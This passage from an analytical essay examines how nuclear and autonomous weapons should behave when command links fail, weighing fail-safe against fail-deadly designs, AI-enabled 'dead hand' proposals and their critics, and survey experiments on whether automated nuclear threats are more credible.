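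Such announcements might discourage a neighbour from using its exploit, but they also make a broken link grounds for nuclear war. Under the second team's plan, a commander who lost contact as SAC did in 1961 would have had to decide whether a relay station had failed because of a successful attack. Schneider and colleagues quote these plans but do not count how many teams wrote them, so the game shows that the temptation exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

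The researchers also made the exploit stronger than any a state is likely to have, unless its enemy runs a highly centralised system with few backups. They wanted to see whether even an extreme weapon would change behaviour. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for a real crisis. Three hours in a seminar room also cannot reproduce the fear of killing millions of people.

### Links that are harder to cut

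Under either default, having several independent links makes it harder for an attacker to cut off communication. According to Harvey, the American command system is meant to have at least two survivable, physically distinct links between the president and the forces, with two-way links where possible. Someone who sends a veto over a one-way link gets no confirmation that it arrived. Schneider and colleagues recommend fewer central hubs and more paths between command posts, partly because an attacker who is unsure that an exploit will work may not use it.

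Schneider also argues that complex networks raise the risk of accidental nuclear use, which is a drawback of adding links. The number of links matters less than whether they share a point of failure. SAC had several lines in 1961, and one fault cut them all. This kind of common-cause failure also limits the value of extra sensors.

Under default-to-hold, launch orders need authentication because a forged order causes a false launch, whereas under default-to-launch, vetoes need it because a forged veto causes a missed response. Strict checks on vetoes would stop a forger, but they would also stop a loyal officer who had lost the code, and the weapons would then fire. The always/never dilemma therefore remains, but the effect of a lost code is reversed, since under default-to-hold it would have prevented a launch.

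A genuine sender can also pass on false information. Schneider considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most dangerous kind for escalation. Harvey writes that a president in a modern nuclear crisis would want to know, among other things, "Right now, to whom am I talking?" and how the advisers know their information is accurate.

Silence cannot be authenticated. A headquarters could send a coded "all is well" signal at fixed times, and the receiver could be sure who had sent it. But if the signal stopped, the receiver, like SAC in 1961, would be unable to tell a cut cable from a destroyed headquarters.

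### Graded responses and inquiry

The length of a silence gives some evidence of its cause, because people repair most faults. Suppose accidental outages last 45 minutes on average and are exponentially distributed, like the veto times in the earlier model. About 26% would last more than an hour, 0.5% more than four hours and 0.03% more than six. A system that waited four hours before reacting would ignore almost all accidental outages.

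Real outages probably include more long ones than this model predicts. One of the centres at F.E. Warren was still offline four days later, although technicians were keeping it off to study the fault. But the response need not be all or nothing. A graded response might go through these steps:

1. After a missed signal, try another route.
2. If that fails, look for signs of an attack through a channel that shares nothing with the dead link.
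3. If the silence continues, protect the weapons and crews without making a launch easier.
4. Transfer authority to someone else only if there is positive evidence of an attack.

SAC's officers took the second step in 1961 when they contacted the bomber, and the security teams at F.E. Warren did much the same when they inspected the silos. Britain's reported rule follows the same logic, since a submarine commander may open only the first envelope after four hours without naval broadcasts.

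Before an automated system responds to a lost link, it should check whether the leaders are alive as well as whether the link works. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that Perimeter treats a dead link after a nuclear explosion as a sign that the leaders are dead. They might be alive and trying to call, and a second inquiry by radio or through another command post would make this mistake less likely. North Korea's law does not mention any inquiry before its automatic strike. Like a longer veto window, an inquiry gives an attacker more time, so it suits hidden submarines better than missiles in silos.

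### Weapons that lose contact

Enemies routinely jam the links to uncrewed vehicles, so the Pentagon has had to write a rule for conventional weapons that lose contact. Its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, treats lost contact as a fault. The original 2012 version lists "communications degradation" and enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure that could lead to unintended attacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

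In 2012 the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from engaging new targets after losing contact, but not targets that an operator had "previously selected". The rule was default-to-hold for new targets but closer to default-to-launch for targets already selected, because a drone could continue an attack that someone had ordered, and without contact the operator could not call it off.

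The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains a more general rule. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions before it continues. Without a link it cannot get instructions, so it would have to stop. But the rule allows a weapon that loses its link to carry on if it can stay within those limits.

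The 2023 directive also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons, once before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review only if they have no mode designed for autonomous operation. A drone built to start choosing its own targets after losing contact would have such a mode, so it would need approval unless another exemption covered it.

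In 2023, the exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles expanded to cover networked defences located away from the base and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The people supervising these weapons may be far away and rely on a link that an enemy can jam. If the link fails, the human on the loop can no longer stop the weapon, and it can keep firing unless it was designed to hold.

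A single drone that holds fire when it loses its link usually misses one target. Holding fire also rewards jamming, just as default-to-hold rewards decapitation, so armed forces have a reason to let weapons continue without a link. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. How such a weapon behaves after losing its link may depend on a setting that its users can change.

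The rule may change soon. The update that the president ordered in June 2026 was due in early September, but the department had apparently not published a new text by early December. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rushed revision, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new text shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

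A Senate panel has approved a bill that would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, and "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Manual control of a distant weapon depends on a link that jamming can cut, so designers would still have to decide what the weapon does when nobody can reach it.

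## Fail-safe, fail-deadly and the dispute over which state is safe

Long before weapon designers did, railway engineers had to decide what a machine should do when its operator loses control of it. On the first trains with air brakes, the driver applied the brakes by sending compressed air down a pipe, so a burst pipe left the train without brakes. In the automatic brake that George Westinghouse introduced in 1872, pressure in the pipe instead holds the brakes off. If the pipe bursts or the carriages separate, the pressure drops and air stored in each carriage applies the brakes.

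In engineering, a safe state is the one a system enters after a fault because it does the least harm. For a train, that usually means standing still, but a train on fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps going until it is out of the tunnel. A safe state also has to last. In 2013 the air brakes on a parked oil train in Quebec lost pressure after someone shut down its engine, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people.

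An airliner can't stop in flight, so engineers design it to keep flying after a fault. A second engine can carry it to an airport, and spare computers take over from a failed one. Engineers call such a system fail-operational.

Whether a nuclear force should stop after a fault, like a train, or keep working, like an airliner in flight, depends on what counts as the system. If the system is a missile, it does least harm unfired, so a fault should leave it in its silo. If the system is deterrence, it has to keep working, because an enemy might attack as soon as it stopped. But the airliner comparison doesn't extend to default-to-launch. A fail-operational nuclear force would have spare commanders and communication links so that someone could still decide whether to fire. A fail-deadly force would retaliate without that decision if command were lost.

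### The case for fail-deadly

Defenders of fail-deadly designs start from the enemy's calculation. Suppose an enemy expects to gain G from a successful surprise attack and to lose H if the victim retaliates. If r is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worthwhile only if

G > r · H

Killing a state's leaders or cutting their communications lowers the probability that it will retaliate. Under default-to-hold, that probability could fall close to zero, which might tempt an enemy with a reliable way to do this to attack. If default-to-launch assures retaliation, paralysing the leadership gains the enemy nothing. The enemy then doesn't attack, and the weapons that nobody could have stopped after such an attack are never launched.

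*Multi-domain* threats can follow the same logic.

An automated response may use a different kind of weapon from the one used in the attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes how a state could commit itself to retaliating by announcing that any attack on its homeland defences would trigger an automated nuclear response.

If the enemy would lose 20 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, even a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. An automatic response therefore adds the most deterrence against an enemy that is almost certain it can prevent retaliation, or that cares little about its losses.

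### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who had both worked on nuclear matters in government or the military, made the best-known recent argument for an automated American response in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argued that new weapons were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and order it, which they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles later cut that to half an hour or less. Hypersonic cruise missiles, then in development, might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them.

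The six-minute figure applies only to a launcher that has already come within roughly 550 kilometres of its target, which is how far a missile travels in six minutes at five times the speed of sound.

Lowther and McGiffin set out four ways to respond:

- Build forces that could absorb a surprise attack, for example with missiles on roads and railways.
- Strike first when intelligence shows that an enemy is about to attack.
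- Put nuclear missiles near the enemy's borders, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control.
- Build a command system based on artificial intelligence.

In the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would detect an attack, choose the pre-approved response that fitted it and direct forces to carry it out. The article mentions no veto window, so it is unclear whether a president who doubted the alarm could stop the response.

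"Dead hand" is a misleading name for the American system. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions and a silent leadership, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux* that it would not necessarily wait for a detonation. It would in effect automate launch on warning, and so lose Perimeter's main advantage, which is that leaders who receive an ambiguous warning do not have to launch immediately.

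Lowther and McGiffin were also more hesitant than their article's title suggests. They wrote that AI was perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a planned option, which is compatible with default-to-hold. They conceded that AI had many failures, and that a machine could not learn nuclear war by repetition the way one had learned the board game Go. They wrote that they were less concerned with which option the United States chose than with whether it dealt with the shrinking time to respond.

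Two months later, Lowther (2019) complained in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that critics had turned the article into a straw man. Lowther wrote that AI was only one of four options, and the real worry was that both the peacetime command system and its hardened backup might fail before a president could respond. Lowther added that sceptics expected AI to be perfect although people also make mistakes under stress, and argued that layers of protection rather than flawless individuals had prevented nuclear accidents. An AI system would need such layers too.

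That is a fair standard, but it also applies to designs that remove the human decision. The layers that caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were largely people comparing one source of data with another. Removing the human decision removes a layer, unless the designer adds another that does not share the machine's faults.

Lowther and McGiffin have continued to argue for a dead hand. War on the Rocks published their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in March 2024, and in *Enhancing Decision-Making*, an episode of the NucleCast podcast, they again called for an AI-enabled command system with a dead hand. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now.

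### Has warning time really shrunk?

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) rejected the premise. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over a long flight, so leaders would get more warning. They might not know where the vehicles would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo threatens ports and coastal cities, not a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched from submarines near Washington have been a real danger for decades.

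O'Brien is convincing about the glide vehicle and the torpedo, but the cruise missile is a harder case. Harvey, writing about Cold War planning, confirms that the threat is old, but also that American planners never dealt with it adequately. An enemy may be tempted to exploit an old weakness, so Lowther and McGiffin still have reason to worry even if they exaggerate what has changed.

### False alarms and missing data

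Field doubted that an AI would have dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983 as Petrov did. A programmer could copy Petrov's reasoning with a rule that ignores any attack of only five missiles. But that rule would not have dismissed the alarm of November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed more than 200 missiles. Officers rejected that alarm because the radars detected nothing. An automated system would need a different rule to do the same, and it is difficult to write the right rule before the fault appears.

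Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who studied automation bias, told Field that designers would have to train an early warning system that learns from examples entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. The 1979 alarm was a simulated attack that had reached a live display, so it might have closely matched the examples used to train such a system.

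O'Brien also objected that a launch system's data would be unreliable. Before a crisis, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts, it may destroy the sensors and communication links. A Go-playing machine receives the exact position of every piece, whereas almost everything a launch system received would be open to doubt. If the system treated missing data as a sign of attack, ordinary battle damage could cause a false launch, but if it tolerated missing data, it might miss the surprise attack it was built to answer.

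O'Brien did see a use for AI in helping analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them sooner could have warned leaders planning to invade Cuba. Yet the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* cautions that AI throughout the command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they rely on, even if humans keep the launch decision.

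### Can anyone test such a system?

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, were more open to AI than O'Brien but asked whether anyone could verify it. Deep learning, the approach they discussed, can reach conclusions that its designers cannot explain, and errors might build up as one system passes information to another. They identified about 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and judged that about 39% could plausibly use deep learning. If the same share applied to the highest estimate of the total, 240, more than 90 systems could plausibly use it, mostly for tasks such as signal processing and communications.

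If 93 such systems each worked correctly 99.9% of the time and their faults were independent, the chance of at least one fault would be about 9%. Most faults would be harmless or easy to spot, but testers would have to know which combinations of faults were neither. Reiner and Wehsener asked whether tests on individual parts could identify those combinations.

Rare errors also take many trials to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system would launch on fewer than one in 10,000 false alarms, testers would need to see about 30,000 independent false alarms without a launch. At the rate of missile display conferences in 1979 and early 1980, it would take about 300 years to accumulate that many real alarms. A computer could easily simulate 30,000 alarms, but they would include only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to program.

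Lowther replied in 2019 that AI's limitations might not last another five or ten years. AI has advanced rapidly since then, which has weakened objections based on what it could not do in 2019, but real cases are still scarce. In September 2026, Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that governments may no longer be able to assume that they can adequately test the technology in their nuclear systems. It called for including AI in fail-safe reviews, which are regular independent checks on how well a country guards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use.

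### The submarine reply

Horowitz told Field that the United States could probably tolerate some loss of warning time as long as its second-strike forces were secure, because it could always retaliate. O'Brien pointed out that some American missile submarines are always at sea. A country that can still retaliate after an attack does not have to decide within six minutes. According to Field, Lowther and McGiffin replied that a second strike happens only after a first strike has already occurred.

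That is true, but an automatic response would not stop missiles already in flight either. It could save the silo missiles and perhaps hit enemy weapons not yet launched. It would save American cities only by deterring the attack in the first place, so the answer depends on automation deterring better than submarines do.

Submarines protect the weapons, but their crews still need an order to launch, and a strike on Washington might leave nobody to send one. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, backup communications, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and a letter of last resort like Britain's. These measures would be easier to understand and test than an AI system. The argument for relying on submarines would weaken if an enemy learned to find them at sea, although the country could then build other forces that are hard to destroy.

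### What can still be undone

The case for fail-safe is that a commander who holds fire can still fire later, but one who launches a missile cannot recall it, unlike the bombers in Strategic Air Command's "fail-safe" procedure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly describes Perimeter as an automatic commitment that would leave little chance to override or de-escalate once triggered.

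Holding is reversible, however, only if the weapons and someone with authority to use them both survive the wait.

| | Weapons survive | Weapons destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority survives | A response is still possible | The response is lost |
| Nobody with authority survives | The response is lost, unless someone gave orders in advance | The response is lost |

A real attack would probably destroy only some of a country's weapons. Missiles in silos might be gone while submarines remained, so a country that waited would lose only part of its response. Even a small surviving force could be devastating, as Soviet planners expected their surviving mobile launchers to be.

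Decapitation is the harder case because the weapons may be intact and still never fire. The fail-deadly side is right that holding can then be as permanent as launching. But a country can restore the choice of whether to launch without letting a machine fire, by transferring authority to a surviving person who could see what had happened before acting.

Both outcomes are permanent, but a false launch starts a nuclear war that need not have happened, while a missed response fails to answer an enemy who has already started one. A defender of fail-deadly designs can call the two equally bad only by counting the enemy's attack as part of the harm of the missed response, on the grounds that the enemy would not have attacked if retaliation had been more certain.

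### Before the attack and after it

That defence concerns what an enemy expects before an attack. It doesn't cover what retaliation would achieve after deterrence has failed. The earlier condition for preferring default-to-launch combined these two considerations in the harm of a missed response, and much of the dispute comes from people who consider only one of them.

Retaliation after an attack could destroy weapons the enemy had kept in reserve, prevent the enemy from profiting, or discourage a later aggressor. It would also kill millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack, and could provoke another strike.

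The strategist Herman Kahn considered an extreme case of this conflict in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a doomsday machine, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded there. The machine had clear strengths as a deterrent, since it was frightening and no appeal or threat could stop it from responding. Kahn still rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would automatically kill far too many people.

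Lowther and McGiffin's system would be far less extreme, because a president could approve limited responses in advance. But it would work the same way, by removing the chance to reconsider. That makes the threat of retaliation more certain before an attack, but it could also force a country that has been attacked into a strike that none of its surviving leaders wanted.

A government could try to keep the threat of automatic retaliation without intending to carry it out by secretly disconnecting its automatic launch system, much as a British prime minister can secretly order the country's submarines to hold fire. But the technicians would know, and a leak would end the deterrent.

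### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Philosophers have argued over whether a country may threaten an act that it would be wrong to carry out. On one common view, it is wrong to intend a wrongful act, even if the occasion for it never comes. The American Catholic bishops took this position in *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), which ruled out intending to kill innocent people as part of a strategy to deter nuclear war.

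Gregory Kavka had argued against that view in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). He thought it can be right to form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong, if a sincere threat is very likely to prevent a terrible attack. But a good and rational person would have trouble forming that intention, because they would know they had no good reason to carry it out.

A machine avoids this difficulty because nobody has to want retaliation when the time comes, but the moral problem remains. Its builders know that it will kill innocent people if deterrence fails, and they have deliberately given up the chance to stop it. Someone who shares the bishops' view could object to building the machine as strongly as to making the threat.

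David Gauthier argued in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation because of the attacks it prevents, it is also rational to carry out that policy when deterrence fails. On this view, a surviving leader would have a reason to retaliate, and a machine would be useful mainly if nobody had survived. Critics can reply that by then the policy's benefits are lost whatever the leader does.

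### Which part of the disagreement is moral

A small model separates the factual part of the dispute from the moral part. Let b be the yearly chance of a surprise attack that would leave a country unable to respond. An automatic system lowers this chance by k but adds a yearly chance u of a false launch. Suppose that each country's destruction is equally large, that the enemy answers any false launch in full, and that m is the weight a decision-maker gives to deaths in the enemy's country compared with deaths at home. The automatic system then causes less expected harm if

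b > (1 + m) · (b − k + u)

The table uses an invented figure of 0.1% a year for b and shows the highest added chance of a false launch at which the system would still be worth having.

| Weight on enemy deaths (m) | System halves the chance of attack | System cuts it by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% a year | 0.08% a year |
| 0.5 | 0.017% a year | 0.047% a year |
| 1 | None | 0.03% a year |

People who agree on every probability could still disagree about a system that halves the chance of attack, depending on how they count enemy deaths. Someone who ignores those deaths could accept the system as long as it prevents more attacks than it causes false launches. But a person who counts all deaths equally could not accept it even if it never made a mistake, because each attack it failed to deter would destroy two countries instead of one.

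The model favours the automatic system in one respect, by assuming that the country could never respond without it. Submarines that could survive a strike would already deter many attacks, leaving the system fewer to prevent. The model also leaves out deaths in other countries and any good that retaliation might do, including the value some people place on punishing an aggressor.

O'Brien and Lowther disagree about how much warning new weapons allow, how well the command system would survive and what AI is capable of. These are factual questions, so better evidence could narrow much of the dispute, although a lot of it is secret. Evidence cannot settle how much enemy lives should count, or whether it is acceptable to prepare a wrongful act to prevent a worse one.

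O'Brien's last objection, also a moral one, is that a computer must never decide on the deaths of millions because it cannot be held accountable. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that the president would be accountable, having approved every response in advance. The public would then have someone to blame, but the president would have approved the killing without knowing whether the particular alarm was real.

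## Whether an automatic threat is more credible

The case for an automatic American response assumes that enemies would find it more believable than a threat a president must decide to carry out. If both countries can retaliate, a leader who carries out a nuclear threat invites the destruction of their own country, so the other side may think the leader is bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz add in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that the taboo against using nuclear weapons makes such threats harder to believe. Even a threat to retaliate can look doubtful. Kahn argued, in a passage collected in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), that once a president's anger had cooled, revenge might seem to make less sense than "trying to make the best of a bad situation."

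### Leaving something to chance

A leader who cannot credibly threaten a deliberate attack can still threaten to raise the risk of an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in a chapter of that name in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). In one of his examples, two mountain climbers are tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both. The other may give in to end the danger.

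In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can make a more extreme commitment by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, which makes swerving impossible. If the other driver sees this, that driver knows that no one else can prevent the crash. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling calls this position the "last clear chance", a term from accident law, and argues that the side that leaves it to the opponent often has the advantage.

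An automatic launch system could make a threat more credible in two ways. Without a veto, the state cannot back down, because the response follows once the opponent crosses the line. With a veto that might fail, the state can try to stop the launch, but the opponent still risks a response.

### What a veto does to the commitment

A veto returns the last clear chance to avoid disaster to the side making the threat. An opponent who crosses the line can then expect the leader to cancel a launch that would destroy both countries. Schelling saw the same weakness in American threats generally, because the Soviets would expect the United States to think again and give them what his children called "one more chance".

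A small model shows how much credibility a veto costs. Let h be the chance that a leader would order a nuclear attack if there were no automatic system, s the chance, in the opponent's eyes, that the system is switched on, and x the chance that the leader would cancel its launch. If the machinery always works, the opponent should expect a nuclear response with probability

s · (1 − x) + (1 − s) · h

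The table uses an invented value of 5% for h.

| | Opponent is sure the system is on | Opponent sees a 20% chance that it is on |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 100% | 24% |
| Leader would cancel 90% of launches | 10% | 6% |
| Leader would cancel 95% of launches | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the leader would order an attack 5% of the time and would let an automatic one proceed 5% of the time, so the threat is equally credible under either default. Default-to-launch with a veto is more credible only if a broken link, a short veto window or a reluctance to intervene might keep the leader from cancelling a launch they would never have ordered.

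To prevent false launches, designers try to lengthen the veto window and make communication links more reliable. These changes make the veto easier to use after a false alarm, but they also make it easier for a leader to back down after an opponent defies the threat. A state that relies on an automatic threat for bargaining therefore has a reason to keep its veto unreliable.

A veto reduces a threat's credibility much less if the threat is meant to deter decapitation. The attack would probably kill or cut off the people who hold the veto, so the opponent cannot count on them to use it. A veto reduces credibility most when a leader is alive, in contact and trying to frighten an opponent in a limited dispute.

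### Showing that the system is on

Nobody can see from outside whether a launch system is switched on, whereas a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw out the steering wheel. In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically". By Harriman's account, which Schelling retells, the other Soviet officials at the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling notes that Khrushchev may not have had missiles that could reach Washington at the time.

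Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on a similar performance. But he thought a public statement could have some effect without a machine to carry it out. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Schelling argued that merely stating this policy must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely.

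It would be much harder to prove that an automatic system is on than to announce that it is. A test can show that the equipment works, as Perimeter's did in 1984, but not that the system is active today or that it has no hidden off switch. Foreign inspectors could examine it, but they would learn how to disable it, and its owner could change a setting after they left.

The owner also has a strong reason to announce the system but secretly leave it off, and an opponent who understands this will discount the announcement. In the model, s then falls towards zero, and the threat becomes no more credible than the leader's own willingness to attack.

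However, a threat the opponent doubts can still work, because even a small chance of a nuclear response can deter an opponent with far more to lose than to gain. In the table, a system without a veto still carries a 24% chance of a response when the opponent sees only a 20% chance that it is on. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) similarly require only that the opponent think the claim might be true. They suggest that a state could make the claim more believable with a demonstration, private messages, or public statements that would embarrass its leader if they proved empty. They also expect opponents to consider what is at stake, since few leaders would accept such a danger for a minor gain.

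### Three experiments on a Russian threat

No government is known to have used a fully automatic nuclear system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain to test whether an automatic threat is more credible. They registered their predictions in advance and published the results in the journal *International Organization*.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is committed to defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

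In the human-controlled version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, "a computer—rather than Putin" would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed that Putin gave the order. In the automated version, they have also confirmed that the system is on.

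Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. Finally, they answered a question about the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO respected the line.

The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults, about 400 for each version. Automation raised the average perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also made people less willing to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed in the automated version and 10.9% in the human-controlled version. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it, perhaps because of Britain's commitment to Estonia or because they thought Russia was bluffing.

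Schwartz and Horowitz then repeated the experiment without the sentences about who would make the final decision. They reasoned that the original wording was strong, since a real system might well include an override, and that it could have exaggerated the effect of automation. The second study, in February 2024, tested the new wording on about 1,060 members of the public, and the third, in October 2024, tested it on 117 Members of Parliament. Because so few MPs were available, each read both versions, in random order.

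| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

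In the second study, the difference in support for crossing the line was in the predicted direction but could have been due to chance. Among MPs, the pattern was reversed. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both versions but were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. That 9-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to a net change of about ten people.

In the 2025 draft of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz also describe a vaguer threat, which every participant read first, in which Putin warned NATO not to attack Russian forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the first study, 54% supported crossing the line after the vague warning and 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. For the public, making the threat explicit seems to have mattered at least as much as automating it, although the fixed order makes this comparison less reliable.

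### Belief, accidents and backing down

Commitment theory predicts that automation makes a threat more believable and that this belief makes the target back down. Only the first study found both effects, and even there, according to the 2025 draft, perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on people's willingness to cross the line. The MPs became more cautious but, on average, did not find the threat any more believable.

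Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for the automated threat, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if MPs could point to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

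Fear of accidents does not necessarily strengthen a red line, though Schwartz and Horowitz suggest it could be a further reason to back down. A threat gives the target a reason to obey only if obeying makes nuclear use less likely. In the first study, automation raised both the perceived risk of accidental nuclear use if NATO respected the line and the perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed it, but it raised the first slightly more. Automation gave participants an additional reason to respect the line if their estimate for crossing it covered only intended responses, but not if it also included accidents. The wording of the questions allows either reading.

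A risk that continues either way could still push the target to settle the crisis quickly, if it believes Russia would then switch the system off. The risk could equally push the target to destroy the system, an option the experiments did not cover.

MPs did not share the public's view that automation makes accidents more likely. They put the risk at 28.2% for the automated threat and 26.3% for the human-controlled one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz think MPs may have trusted states more to test such a system before using it. If so, that trust may be misplaced, because there are few real alarms to test the system on.

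The expected diplomatic damage did not appear either. In the first study, automation did not significantly increase the public's sense of threat, its support for military spending or its opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that an explicit nuclear threat had already pushed some of these answers close to the ends of the response scales, so automation had little room to change them.

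In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This is accurate for the first study but oversimplifies the three studies taken together. There is reasonably good evidence that automation can make a threat more frightening to the British public, but weaker evidence that it would change what a government does.

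The experiments also tested a coercive threat, in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons first to protect an invasion and its leader is alive throughout. Automation might add less credibility when the aim is to deter a nuclear strike on Moscow, because retaliation for such a strike is already easier to believe, or it might add more if the strike would otherwise leave nobody to give the order. Survey respondents also do not face the fear, secret intelligence or pressure from allies that leaders would face in a crisis. The experiments measured only the target's reactions, so they cannot show whether a leader would dare to switch such a system on.

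### Testing the default itself

None of the three studies isolated the effect of the override default. The human-controlled threat was default-to-hold, since Putin had to decide. The automated threat in the first study had no human veto, while the later versions did not specify whether one existed. The automated versions also mentioned artificial intelligence and a specific trigger, so participants could have reacted to either of those instead of the loss of human control. Comparing the first two studies cannot settle this, because the researchers changed the wording of both threats and ran the studies five months apart.

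An experiment on the default would describe the same AI system, sensors and trigger to everyone and randomly vary only what happens after the system detects an attack:

- It prepares a nuclear strike and waits for the leader's order.
- It launches after ten minutes unless the leader cancels.
- It launches, and nobody can cancel.

Participants would estimate the chance of nuclear use, including by accident, both if their country crossed the line and if it did not. They would also estimate how likely the leader was to cancel. If commitment theory is right, participants should find the threat with a veto hardly more credible than the one that waits for an order, as long as they expect the leader to cancel. The difference in credibility should be larger in a version where the triggering attack would probably kill the leader.

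The researchers would also need to vary the evidence that the system is on. Some participants would read that intelligence agencies had confirmed it, and others that the leader had announced it but nobody could check. Detecting a five-point difference in support between any two of the three defaults would take about 1,600 people per default, or 4,800 in all. Detecting whether the evidence changed the effect of the default by five points would take about four times as many.

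A laboratory game could include the side making the threat, which a survey would leave out. Pairs of players would bargain over money, with a computer that destroys both players' winnings if one crosses a line. The threatening player could secretly leave the computer off or keep a veto. Repeated rounds would show how often players bluff, whether opponents learn to ignore their announcements, and how often someone who meant to veto the destruction runs out of time.

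## What governments have promised about humans in nuclear launch decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. At face value, their statements rule out the system in the British experiments, in which a computer made the final decision to launch. They may not rule out default-to-launch with a veto, because someone who can stop a launch might count as controlling it. None of the key passages mentions silence or vetoes, so this depends on their exact wording.

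### What each state has said

In August 2022 the United States, France and Britain promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. They made the promise in a joint paper to a conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring such weapons. Two months earlier, Britain had promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet quotes the joint paper and most of the other national statements.

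The US government promised in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. Congress also made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

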